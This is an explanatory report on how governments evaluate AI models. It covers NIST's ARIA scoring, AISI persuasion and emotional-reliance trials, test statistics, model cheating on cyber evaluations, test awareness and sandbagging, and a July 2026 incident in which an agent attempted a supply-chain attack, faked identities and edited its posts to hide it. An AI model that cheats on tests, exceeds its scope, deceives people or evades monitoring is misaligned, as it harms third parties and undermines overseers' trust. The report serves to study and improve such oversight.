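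Each application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST sent it a short script of prompts to check that it worked as its developer claimed. In red teaming, people tried to break its guardrails, the rules about what it must withhold and what it must provide. In field testing, ordinary users pursued a goal, such as planning a meal or a trip, and chatted until they felt they had what they needed. They then filled in a questionnaire about whether the information seemed accurate and complete, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Capability tests have no equivalent of that last question, though it measures users' intentions rather than their later actions.

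NIST's seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues. Of their 1,582 annotations, 964 concerned risk and only 62 concerned the dynamics of the dialogue, such as how it ended. In the risk annotations, they gave 630 definite answers on whether the application had violated a guardrail, of which 185 (29%) were yes. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes a process of training, feedback and calibration meant to make such judgements systematic and repeatable. After calibration, the annotators found a violation in 49 of 267 judgements (18%).

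The calibrated set is less than half the size of the earlier one, so some of the fall may come from which dialogues it covers. The difference is still large enough to matter for assurance. If a buyer required a violation rate below a quarter of judgements, the applications as a group would fail on the earlier count and pass on the calibrated one. Open conversations have no answer key, so human judgement is necessary, but the results then depend partly on the people judging.

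### Measurement trees and the Meal Planner

The pilot produced expert labels, questionnaire answers and the results of attacks, all in different units. NIST combines them in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. It then arranges the answers in a measurement tree. The individual answers are the leaves, and each node above them has a summary function that computes its value from the nodes directly below:

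value of node = *F*(value of child 1, …, value of child *k*).

The function *F* can be an average, a maximum or something more complex, and it can differ from node to node. One of Greenberg and colleagues' examples has four leaves, with values 1 and 3 under one node and 2 and 2 under another. If every node takes the mean, both middle nodes equal 2 and so does the top. If every node takes the maximum, the middle nodes equal 3 and 2 and the top equals 3. The choice of function changes the result even though the data are the same.

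In the pilot, that choice made a large difference to one meal-planning application, a fine-tuned open-source model. NIST (2025) gives these scores for it:

| Testing level | Annotators' score | Testers' own score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | — | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |

The overall score was 6.30. Greenberg and colleagues confirm that the top node takes the maximum of the three testing levels. The mean would have been

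(6.30 + 3.39 + 2.80) / 3 = 4.16.

Using the maximum makes sense for safety because two good results should not offset a bad failure in another kind of test. But the overall score then depends only on the worst result. The meal planner's field-testing score could have doubled to 5.60 without changing the overall score.

The maximum also exaggerates risk when measurements are noisy, because it tends to pick a level whose score was too high by chance. If three levels had the same true score and each measurement had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, the maximum would on average be about 0.85 points too high. Noise is a concern for this application because it has only eight model-testing prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues caution that the high scores come from small samples and then pass up through the tree.

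The evaluators offer three possible explanations for the gap between model testing and field testing. Users may have missed problems that annotators caught, the model may handle automated prompts poorly, or the prompts may not resemble how people plan meals. NIST's detailed scores help to choose between these explanations. Annotators answered the same five questions about both sets of dialogues, and their average score was 6.30 for the scripted dialogues and 2.84 for the field dialogues. Since the annotators also saw far less risk in the field dialogues, inattentive users cannot explain most of the gap. The script is a plausible cause, because it includes a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". But with so few dialogues, the model's poor handling of automated prompts also remains a possible explanation.

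The TV application shows why NIST collects both kinds of judgement. Its field testers typically reported no spoilers, while annotators scored it 3.26 for guardrail violations in the same level of testing. The testers also rated it midway between helpful and unhelpful, and between complete and incomplete. Withholding permitted information also counts as a violation, so the application may have avoided spoilers partly by saying too little, which questions about spoilers alone would not have revealed.

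NIST warns that comparing the example scores is not meaningful, because each belongs to a different application doing a different task. Because each overall score is a maximum, the scores also come from different kinds of test: model testing for the meal planner, red teaming for the travel application and field testing for the TV application. Greenberg and colleagues also rule out ranking until they can attach measures of uncertainty to the scores. Even then, their mathematics permits only a partial ordering. One application ranks below another only if the two trees have the same structure and functions, and the first has an equal or lower score at every node. If one chatbot does better with ordinary users and the other resists attack better, neither ranks above the other.

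This describes two such products more accurately than a single ranking would, though it will frustrate buyers who want a league table. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, similarly calls a single number "often insufficient" in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. NIST sets no pass mark. ARIA's lead told AFCEA, an American association for defence communications and electronics, that the programme is research and that NIST did not design it for oversight or certification.

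### Persuasion

AISI's social research uses far larger samples and narrower questions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments on political opinion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). AISI ran them with researchers from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. The 76,977 participants, all UK adults, rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

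Among models without special training, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most persuasive. It shifted opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3. These are large effects for conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

Since the models argued about 707 issues using randomly assigned strategies, the researchers could also estimate what makes a model persuasive.

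| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size but with different final training | 3.5 |
| Selecting replies that a second model predicts will persuade (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
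| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

Personal information had a surprisingly small effect, given how much public worry concerns messages tailored to each voter. The reply-selection result is a bigger problem for safety institutes. The researchers trained a model to predict how far each reply would shift opinion, generated at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and sent the best one. This raised a small open-source model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources can therefore build a persuasive system from a model that no institute would class as frontier, and testing only the largest companies' products would miss it.

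Greater persuasion also came with lower accuracy. The researchers checked 466,769 factual claims, mostly with an AI system whose ratings they validated against those of professional fact-checkers, and judged 81% of them accurate. When they told the March version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive overall, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

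The likelier explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of good ones, not that false claims persuade better than true ones. In one condition, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, and it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Voters receive the inaccurate claims whichever explanation is right.

AISI acknowledges in *How do AI models persuade?* that there is little evidence so far of AI models being used for malicious persuasion on a large scale. It also doubts that people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid survey. Participants stayed for an average of seven turns when two would have earned their fee, which weakens that doubt a little. But they had signed up for a study, and a campaign would have to find people willing to start the conversation.

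A change in someone's opinion may also be a poor guide to what they do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 people in the UK. Participants talked to a model about one of eight real petitions and could then sign it on a separate website with their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, the persuasive one raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also made participants more likely to donate to the group behind the petition.

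The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. Instructing the model to use facts worked well for changing opinions but produced the smallest gain in signatures, 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a strategy that let the model combine all the techniques. Persuasive conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and produced signatures mainly among people who already had.

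These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 15 data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and with eight it has to reach about 0.7, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes any relationship harder to detect. It is more convincing that factual argument performed poorly in both experiments. That result is enough to undermine the shortcut of measuring opinions and assuming that behaviour follows. AISI deserves some credit for testing the assumption behind its own best-known study.

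### Emotional reliance and everyday use

Persuasion experiments usually involve one conversation, but attachment takes time to develop. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second group of 1,506 had a single conversation and returned a month later.

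AISI needed to vary how much the chatbot behaved like a friend while keeping everything else about it the same. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait. A multiplier, λ, set the direction and strength of the change. At λ = 0 the model behaved normally. At +1 it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in a continuing relationship, while at −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B along this range and randomly assigned participants to them. They also assigned some people to discuss personal matters and others politics.

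The friendlier versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Users did not find them more helpful at any stage. Users of the friendlier versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this difference widened over the month. They also felt 10 points better understood, though that feeling faded with time. The researchers interpret the pattern as a separation of liking from wanting, also described in addiction, in which people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. After four weeks, the conversations had produced no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

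Calling these results "addiction" would overstate them. Six points of extra sadness is a modest effect, and the rise came mostly in the final week, when participants knew that their daily access was ending. The lack of a benefit isn't evidence of harm, but it does weaken the claim that a friendly chatbot relieves loneliness, at least for ordinary adults over a month. The subject of conversation affected reliance on the AI more than the chatbot's manner did. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 for the friendlier versions. Users who discuss their problems with a chatbot could therefore still depend on it even if its developer made it more formal.

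Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed participants and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. An evaluation that covered only companion apps would miss most of this use.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, reach a similar conclusion from outside government. They argue that people often come across emotional support from AI by accident, while using it for something else, and then return for more. They review a study, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day over 28 days. Participants' preference for seeking support from other people fell by 10.3%, and their preference for AI rose by 11.6%.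 AI support may therefore replace human support as well as supplement it, which the AISI trial's measures of attachment cannot show by themselves. However, stated preferences may not match where people turn in a crisis.

The AI Security Institute has also studied how people use chatbots to find political information, and whether they want AI to behave like a person. These studies of ordinary use complement the persuasion experiments, because a voter who asks a chatbot about a party's tax policy is not usually using a model instructed to change their mind.

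### Speed, cost and context

Studies with people are slow. NIST published the first version of its ARIA plan in May 2024 and its pilot report, which covered seven applications, almost 18 months later, in November 2025. *Science* published the persuasion experiments exactly a year after the first participants took part. By comparison, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range in four days. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) argues that persuasion research often covers a single family of models or an earlier generation, so it cannot show how persuasive current models are.

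These studies also take a lot of time. At nine minutes each, the 91,000 persuasive conversations in the *Science* study took nearly 14,000 hours of participants' time, not counting the work of checking claims and analysing results. The findings also depend on the setting in which they were obtained. A result about British adults and British political issues may not hold in Brazil, and a chatbot that plans meals safely may give poor advice on medicines. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues concede much of this in ARIA's design document. They write that work that depends on context is usually slow and hard to expand, and that automating it can remove the context without anyone noticing.

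Supporters of real-world evaluation reply that faster tests often measure the wrong thing. Reva Schwartz, lead author of ARIA's planning documents, and her colleagues argued in *Reality Check* (2025) that understanding AI's effects in the world requires a new system of evaluation, not just better benchmarks. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, uses a framework called CIRCLE to plan field tests and red teaming around particular outcomes. For a housing agency, the outcome might be how often caseworkers correct a wrong ranking. A study designed around that one question could be much smaller than a general survey of the tool's effects.

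In September 2026 NIST published its *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for others to use. This reasonably addresses the problem of context, because an agency that runs its own field test gets results for its own staff and applicants. The work is still expensive, though, and the agency pays for it instead of NIST. Many small public bodies could not afford it.

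AISI's experiments suggest that evaluators can better address the problem of speed by measuring the effect of a property that many models share, instead of the effect of one product. Kirk and colleagues did this with their friendliness scale. They also used an AI grader to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same trait, and found that models had become more relationship-seeking by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28 on the friendliness scale. An evaluator can place a new model on that scale without recruiting anyone, and use the trial's results to estimate how people might respond.

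The estimate assumes that people react to a new model as they did to Llama at the same dose, but they might bond more readily with a more capable model for reasons the scale doesn't capture. AISI's petition experiments showed that such substitutes can mislead, because changes in opinion were not a reliable proxy for changes in behaviour, though they had seemed a sensible one. Evaluators could use the cheap measure for every release and repeat the human trial every year or two to check that the measure still predicts how people react.

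## How far can the test results be trusted?

A test result can mislead because of luck, because the evaluators didn't bring out the model's full ability, because the model cheated or recognised the test, or because the task resembled the real danger less than its designers hoped. Repeating the test reduces only the error due to luck.

### Chance

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can finish a cyber range on one run and get stuck on the next. Ten runs give only an estimate of the true success rate, the share the model would finish over a very large number of runs. Statisticians often express the uncertainty as a 95% Wilson interval, a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of the cases where they use the method. For *k* successes in *n* runs, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

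(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

A model that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs has an estimated success rate of 0.717 ± 0.227, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

Some of AISI's best-known comparisons use samples this small. In May 2026, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, which gives intervals of 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear about a quarter of the time. The 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are firmer evidence, with an interval of 76% to 100%.

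Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many runs. AISI would need about 250 runs to estimate a rate of 80% to within five percentage points. A run on Zero Energy typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so 250 runs would cost about $42,000 for one model on one range.

AISI addresses this by repeating tasks more selectively. Evaluators normally decide in advance how often to repeat every task, so they keep testing tasks whose results are already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that works with Inspect and determines during the evaluation when to stop sampling. For each task and for the whole group of tasks, it tracks a credible interval, the range in which the true rate probably lies given the data so far. Sampling stops when the interval is narrower than a target set by the evaluator, or when further runs no longer change it. Otherwise,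 the evaluation runs to its planned length.

Stopping a test early is riskiest when a model succeeds very rarely, because a single success may be the most important finding in a safety test. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. It also records every decision to stop, and evaluators can first run it in a "shadow mode" that reports what it would have skipped without skipping anything.

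*Knowing When to Stop*, Toby Pilditch's paper on the tool, tested it on evaluations of 2,000 trials each (200 items, with 10 repetitions per item). The tool cut between 57% and 97% of the trials across nine settings, and the overall conclusions matched those of the full runs. However, these were public benchmarks of things like mathematics and writing. A range that AISI runs only ten times has far fewer trials to cut, though each one saved is worth more.

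### Weak elicitation

A low score may only mean that the evaluators stopped too soon. In work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that larger token budgets produced higher success rates on cyber tasks, and concluded that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. AISI later studied computing budgets and found that raising the limit changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve, and how fast frontier models appeared to improve.

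According to AISI, fixed token budgets particularly underestimate newer models. A plausible reason is that newer models can keep making progress with extra tokens, while older ones soon get stuck. If so, a cap would make the gap between generations look smaller than it is.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful attempt as a lower bound on capability, because the model can do at least that much. A failed attempt does not prove that the model can't do the task. GPT-5.5, for example, failed one of AISI's longest cyber tasks until the institute lifted the token limit, without changing the model.

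A model's failure on a test is more informative if evaluators show how its score changes with the token budget. If the model does no better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, a further increase probably won't help it much. If its score is still rising when it reaches the token limit, the limit determined the result. Even when the score has levelled off, someone may find better tools or instructions, and some attackers can spend much longer looking for them than an institute that has to finish testing by a release date.

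### Cheating, and models that recognise a test

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, while cheating can have the opposite effect. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models cheated on its cyber tasks. AISI counted it as cheating if a model went outside the task's scope or broke a rule to take a shortcut. A second AI system read the records of each run and flagged attempts to cheat.

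All five models cheated without being prompted to. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports each model's cheating rate over 475 runs. The intervals in the table, calculated from those rates with the Wilson formula, are probably a little too narrow because repeated runs of the same task tend to give similar results.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% interval |
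|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11% to 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10% to 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7% to 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6% to 11% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to put down to chance, but most of the gaps between neighbours could be due to chance. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks how a developer trains a model matters a good deal. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for answers. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

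Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was unreliable, because they described it as wrong less than half the time, sometimes perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. It often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI therefore has people review the records of its published capability evaluations, and says that to the best of its knowledge no reported result was achieved by cheating. It can't claim much more than that, because reviewers may miss some cheating.

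The American institute has had similar trouble. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a search of its old evaluation logs with an AI tool. NIST reports that the search found several cases in which models had obtained solutions or exploited the way a test was scored, and that people checked each case. So the institute had missed some cheating when it first ran those tests.

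If a tenth of all runs reached the target only through an unnoticed shortcut, a true success rate of 50% would appear as 60%. In a sample of ten runs, chance alone can produce a larger error. More runs reduce the error from chance but not the error from shortcuts, so after 1,000 runs the score would still be about ten points too high.

A model may also notice that it is in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) left GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* because it recognised simulations too readily for them to trust the results. They also found that more recent Anthropic models showed more awareness that someone might be testing their behaviour, and that models with this awareness generally behaved better. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The researchers still treat bad behaviour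 as important evidence, partly because some models say they are in a simulation even during real use.

In a capability test, the worry is instead that a model that recognises the test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning, and recommends keeping that reasoning open to inspection. AISI's cheating results suggest that evaluators should not rely on written reasoning alone.

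### From a simplified task to harm in the world

Even an honest, well-elicited and precise score may measure the wrong thing. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), evaluators judge danger by identifying the ways a system could cause harm, then designing proxy tasks to estimate whether it could cause harm in those ways. The paper argues that effective regulation requires the assumptions behind these steps to be explicit.

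The Zero Energy result supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra could attack a well-defended company from start to finish, but only under three assumptions: that the simulated network resembles real ones, that human defenders would not have stopped the attack, and that an attacker could obtain the model without its safeguards. The range's designers worked hardest on the resemblance, and AISI states openly that the safeguards were off. The assumption about defenders is harder to justify. Ghanem says that ordinary capture-the-flag tasks represent defensive monitoring poorly and that AISI has been adding defensive tools to its ranges, but a tool that raises an alarm does not replace a security team that responds to it.

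Those assumptions could all make the danger look greater than it is, but a range can also make it look smaller. AISI tests whether a model can break into one particular network, whereas many criminals would break into any network that pays. If a model could break into one company's network in a hundred, it would usually fail a test on a single network, but an attacker who used it against a thousand companies could expect to get into about ten.

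More runs on the same range can't show how much these errors matter. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a score can be used to predict how a model will do on further tasks from the same set, but it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. To find out, evaluators have to compare test scores with something closer to the real outcome. AISI did this in biology by testing some model-written protocols in a laboratory. The equivalent in cyber security would be an attack on a real network with its owner's permission, a service companies already buy from human testers. AISI took a small step in that direction in July 2026, when it had frontier models search its own research platform for misconfigurations.

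### The July 2026 incident and its remedies

The incident in which Mythos 5 attempted its supply-chain attack happened later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says that the 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, and attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five.

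On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It had researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change and, when challenged, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The maintainer had refused the code, but AISI acknowledges that several cases were close calls in which the outcome depended on human vigilance.

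AISI accepts that its own choices contributed to this. The agents had open internet access, no developer filters, and no instruction to leave outsiders alone. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reassess it soon enough. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of scope, though other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI is a public body and its report mostly describes its own mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion, reported by Out-Law, that this was a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

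The incident also showed that one run can affect another, which violates an assumption of the Wilson interval. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. When agents can help each other over the open internet, ten runs may provide much less evidence than ten independent runs would.

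AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had failed to realise that its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. With all 16 additions, it kept attacking in every sample. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with an interval of 4% to 30%).

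Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. This mismatch between what the models said and did depends partly on the wording of the question. It appeared clearly in only three models when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. Still, an evaluator who tests a model's conduct by asking what it would do could get a reassuring answer from a model that then does the opposite.

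AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and committed itself to three changes before resuming them:

- **Internet access.** Staff now have to justify it for each evaluation, where before it was the default in cyber tests, and finer network controls limit what an agent can reach.
- **Monitoring.** AISI watches evaluations as they run, with systems that can flag or block an action that is out of scope. In July its general security monitoring had caught the problem only afterwards.
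- **Design.** Evaluators assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that each task has a solution within the rules.

On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation activity. It called this the first phase of the work. AISI has shared the incident records with METR for an independent review.

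These remedies are sensible, but they make the tests less realistic, because real attackers face no such limits on internet access. If the controls block an online tool that a model needs, the model's score will understate what it could do for an attacker, and results from before and after the change may not be comparable. The monitoring may also become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

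### What a clean result is worth

Better ranges and tighter controls won't help if the test comes too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, says that capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, and that risks now emerge during development. Daws's *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026) describes gaps in both training and evaluation. A test shortly before release can't prevent harm that a model causes inside the company months earlier, or during testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing that July.

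Evaluators are also short of time. Axios describes them as under pressure from both the pace of development and the rising cost of computing. AISI accumulated roughly 180 hours of agent activity on Zero Energy during its four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, and someone may need to check that activity for cheating. In its October guidance, AISI sets out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. It hopes these practices will later inform formal standards but is not trying to make them compulsory.

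Suppose AISI runs a new model ten times on a range, the model never finishes, and the institute reports that it found no serious risk. The Wilson interval for 0 successes in 10 runs extends to about 28%. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would have a 60% chance of failing all ten runs. Someone who ran that model 60 times would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Those 60 runs would cost about $5,000 at the $85 per run that AISI paid with Claude models on its earlier ranges.

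A clean result therefore shows only that this version of the model, with these tools and this budget, did not finish these tasks. It is stronger evidence of inability when the model fell far short, for example by getting stuck at step 3 of 32 and not improving with ten times as many tokens, than when the model ran out of tokens at step 30. Inability is also harder to verify than success, because a reviewer can check whether a success was real by reading the record of one run, but no record can show that a model is unable to do something.

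A developer could reasonably hold off on adding more cyber safeguards after a clean result of the stronger kind. It would still need to watch for misuse after release, and AISI would need to repeat the test for each new version.

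## How do governments get access to unreleased models?

Only the developer has a model before its release, so a safety institute that wants to test each new version needs the developer to share enough of the system early enough for the test to be useful. Britain and the United States arrange this through agreements with developers. The European Union has had legal power to demand access since August 2026, but lawyers dispute whether that power covers models still in testing.

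### Levels of access

A tester can have more or less access to a model, and the right amount depends on the question.

| Access | What a tester can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What ordinary users can get from the model, and how well its safeguards hold | Abilities that the safeguards block |
| Version with reduced safeguards | How much the model could help an attacker who got past its safeguards | Why the model succeeded or failed |
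| Internal reasoning | Signs that the model cheated, misread the task or recognised a test | Anything the model does not write down |
| Weights | Whether further training restores a blocked ability, and what happens inside the model as it answers | How the company built the model and uses it |
| Company records | How the developer trained and tested the model, which version it released, and what went wrong on the way | Anything the company did not record |

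Evaluators can run the surname test on the housing tool through its public interface, but they need more access to test a model on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards off because, with the developer's cyber filters on, a failed attack might show only that the filters worked.

Researchers who have a model's weights can run experiments that are impossible through any interface. AISI's month-long trial of friendly chatbots required changing the model's internal activity, so the researchers used Llama, whose weights Meta publishes. They would have needed the developer's help to run the same trial on a closed model. Developers guard their weights closely because a thief who copied them would have the whole model and could train away its refusals.

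Safety institutes could learn things from a developer's records that they cannot learn by testing its model, but they seldom have access to those records. For instance, an institute could query a model for weeks without learning whether the developer's staff had already been using it for months, or whether an earlier version had escaped from a test.

Evaluation researchers now largely agree that deeper access allows better scrutiny. But deeper access also creates security risks for both sides, because outsiders could copy the developer's weights and the developer could see the tester's questions. If AISI sent its private biology questions through a company's ordinary interface, the company could record them and train its next model on them, which would make that model's test score unreliable.

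Ideally, the tester could run experiments on the model without being able to take the weights, and the developer would not know exactly which tests the tester had run. Suitable methods exist, but evaluators and developers use them much less than they could. Researchers still have to work out which tests justify which level of access, and engineers have to build systems quick enough to use before a release.

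If a developer cannot see what a tester is doing with its model, it cannot notice an accident or a theft, so the tester has to keep good records.

### Voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on the goodwill of frontier developers, but credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release.

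The American arrangements are more formal. On 5 May 2026 CAISSI, then still called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the main terms:

- CAISSI can evaluate models before their public release, assess them again afterwards, and carry out related research.
- Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISSI convenes.
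- Testing can take place in classified environments.

Developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were unreleased at the time.

OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024. A spokesperson told Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, that these were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding, which usually record intentions rather than enforceable duties. This brought the number of companies with agreements to five, not including Meta.

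NIST's announcement does not set a minimum testing period, require anyone to publish the results, or specify what happens if CAISI finds a serious danger the week before a launch. A buyer who hears that CAISI has tested a model therefore does not know how long CAISI had, what it found, or whether the developer changed anything. NIST says the agreements are also meant to give the government a clear picture of international competition in AI, an aim that goes beyond safety.

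### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

Less than a month later, on 2 June, President Trump added a second route by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs several departments to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models".

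A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such models. Operators that can use a powerful model before criminals can have some time to find and fix their own weaknesses.

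The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. This part of the order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The NSA makes the decision about each model, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a consulting role.

The departments had 60 days, until 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said that the tests were final (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported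 a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the campaign group Protect Democracy. There has been no sign of a published version since.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable because, as with AISI's private tasks, publishing a benchmark of hacking skill would help attackers and let developers train on it. Secret rules are harder to justify. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists points out that the order lacks a public definition of a covered model and explicit criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It wants NIST to publish such criteria, and objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. Without published rules, a hospital denied early access cannot tell why, and outsiders cannot check whether the government favours particular firms.

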